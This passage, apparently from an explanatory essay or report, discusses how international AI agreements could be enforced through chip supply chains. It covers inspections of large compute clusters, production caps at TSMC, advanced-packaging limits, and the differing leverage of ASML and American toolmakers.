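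A government that feared the AI systems companies could train with today's chips would need to control those chips. Scher and colleagues' draft does this by requiring inspectors at any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Production limits would make inspection easier, because inspectors who know how many chips leave the fabs need to search only for those made earlier, and the number they must watch grows more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the fab onwards because the supply chain is narrow, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to find.

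### Which proposals need ASML

The Volkskrant proposal depends entirely on ASML. The treaty drafts and the moratorium could work without ASML if the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States took part. Those governments can order fabs to admit inspectors, limit how many AI wafers they make or close a production line. These orders take effect at once and apply to machines that fabs already own.

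There are also few sites to watch. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the processors in AI chips, and that two or three of its plants probably made most of them in 2025. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Few phone chips need that kind of packaging, so a cap on it would target AI chips much more precisely than any limit on EUV. The weakness of such a cap is that companies can build a packaging plant faster and more easily than a fab.

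ASML matters more when a government that hosts fabs refuses to take part, or joins and later withdraws. Belfield's agreement needs equipment controls because a country that couldn't import AI chips might otherwise build its own fab. A moratorium would need them too if it lasted long enough for someone to build new fabs elsewhere.

Washington could make service from American toolmakers conditional on a fab's output, without involving ASML or asking the Netherlands. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a fab needs complete production lines, with parts and service engineers for every kind of machine. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply many of those machines. But they have competitors for many of their tools, and a fab could replace some of those tools over time, whereas ASML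 is the only supplier of EUV machines.
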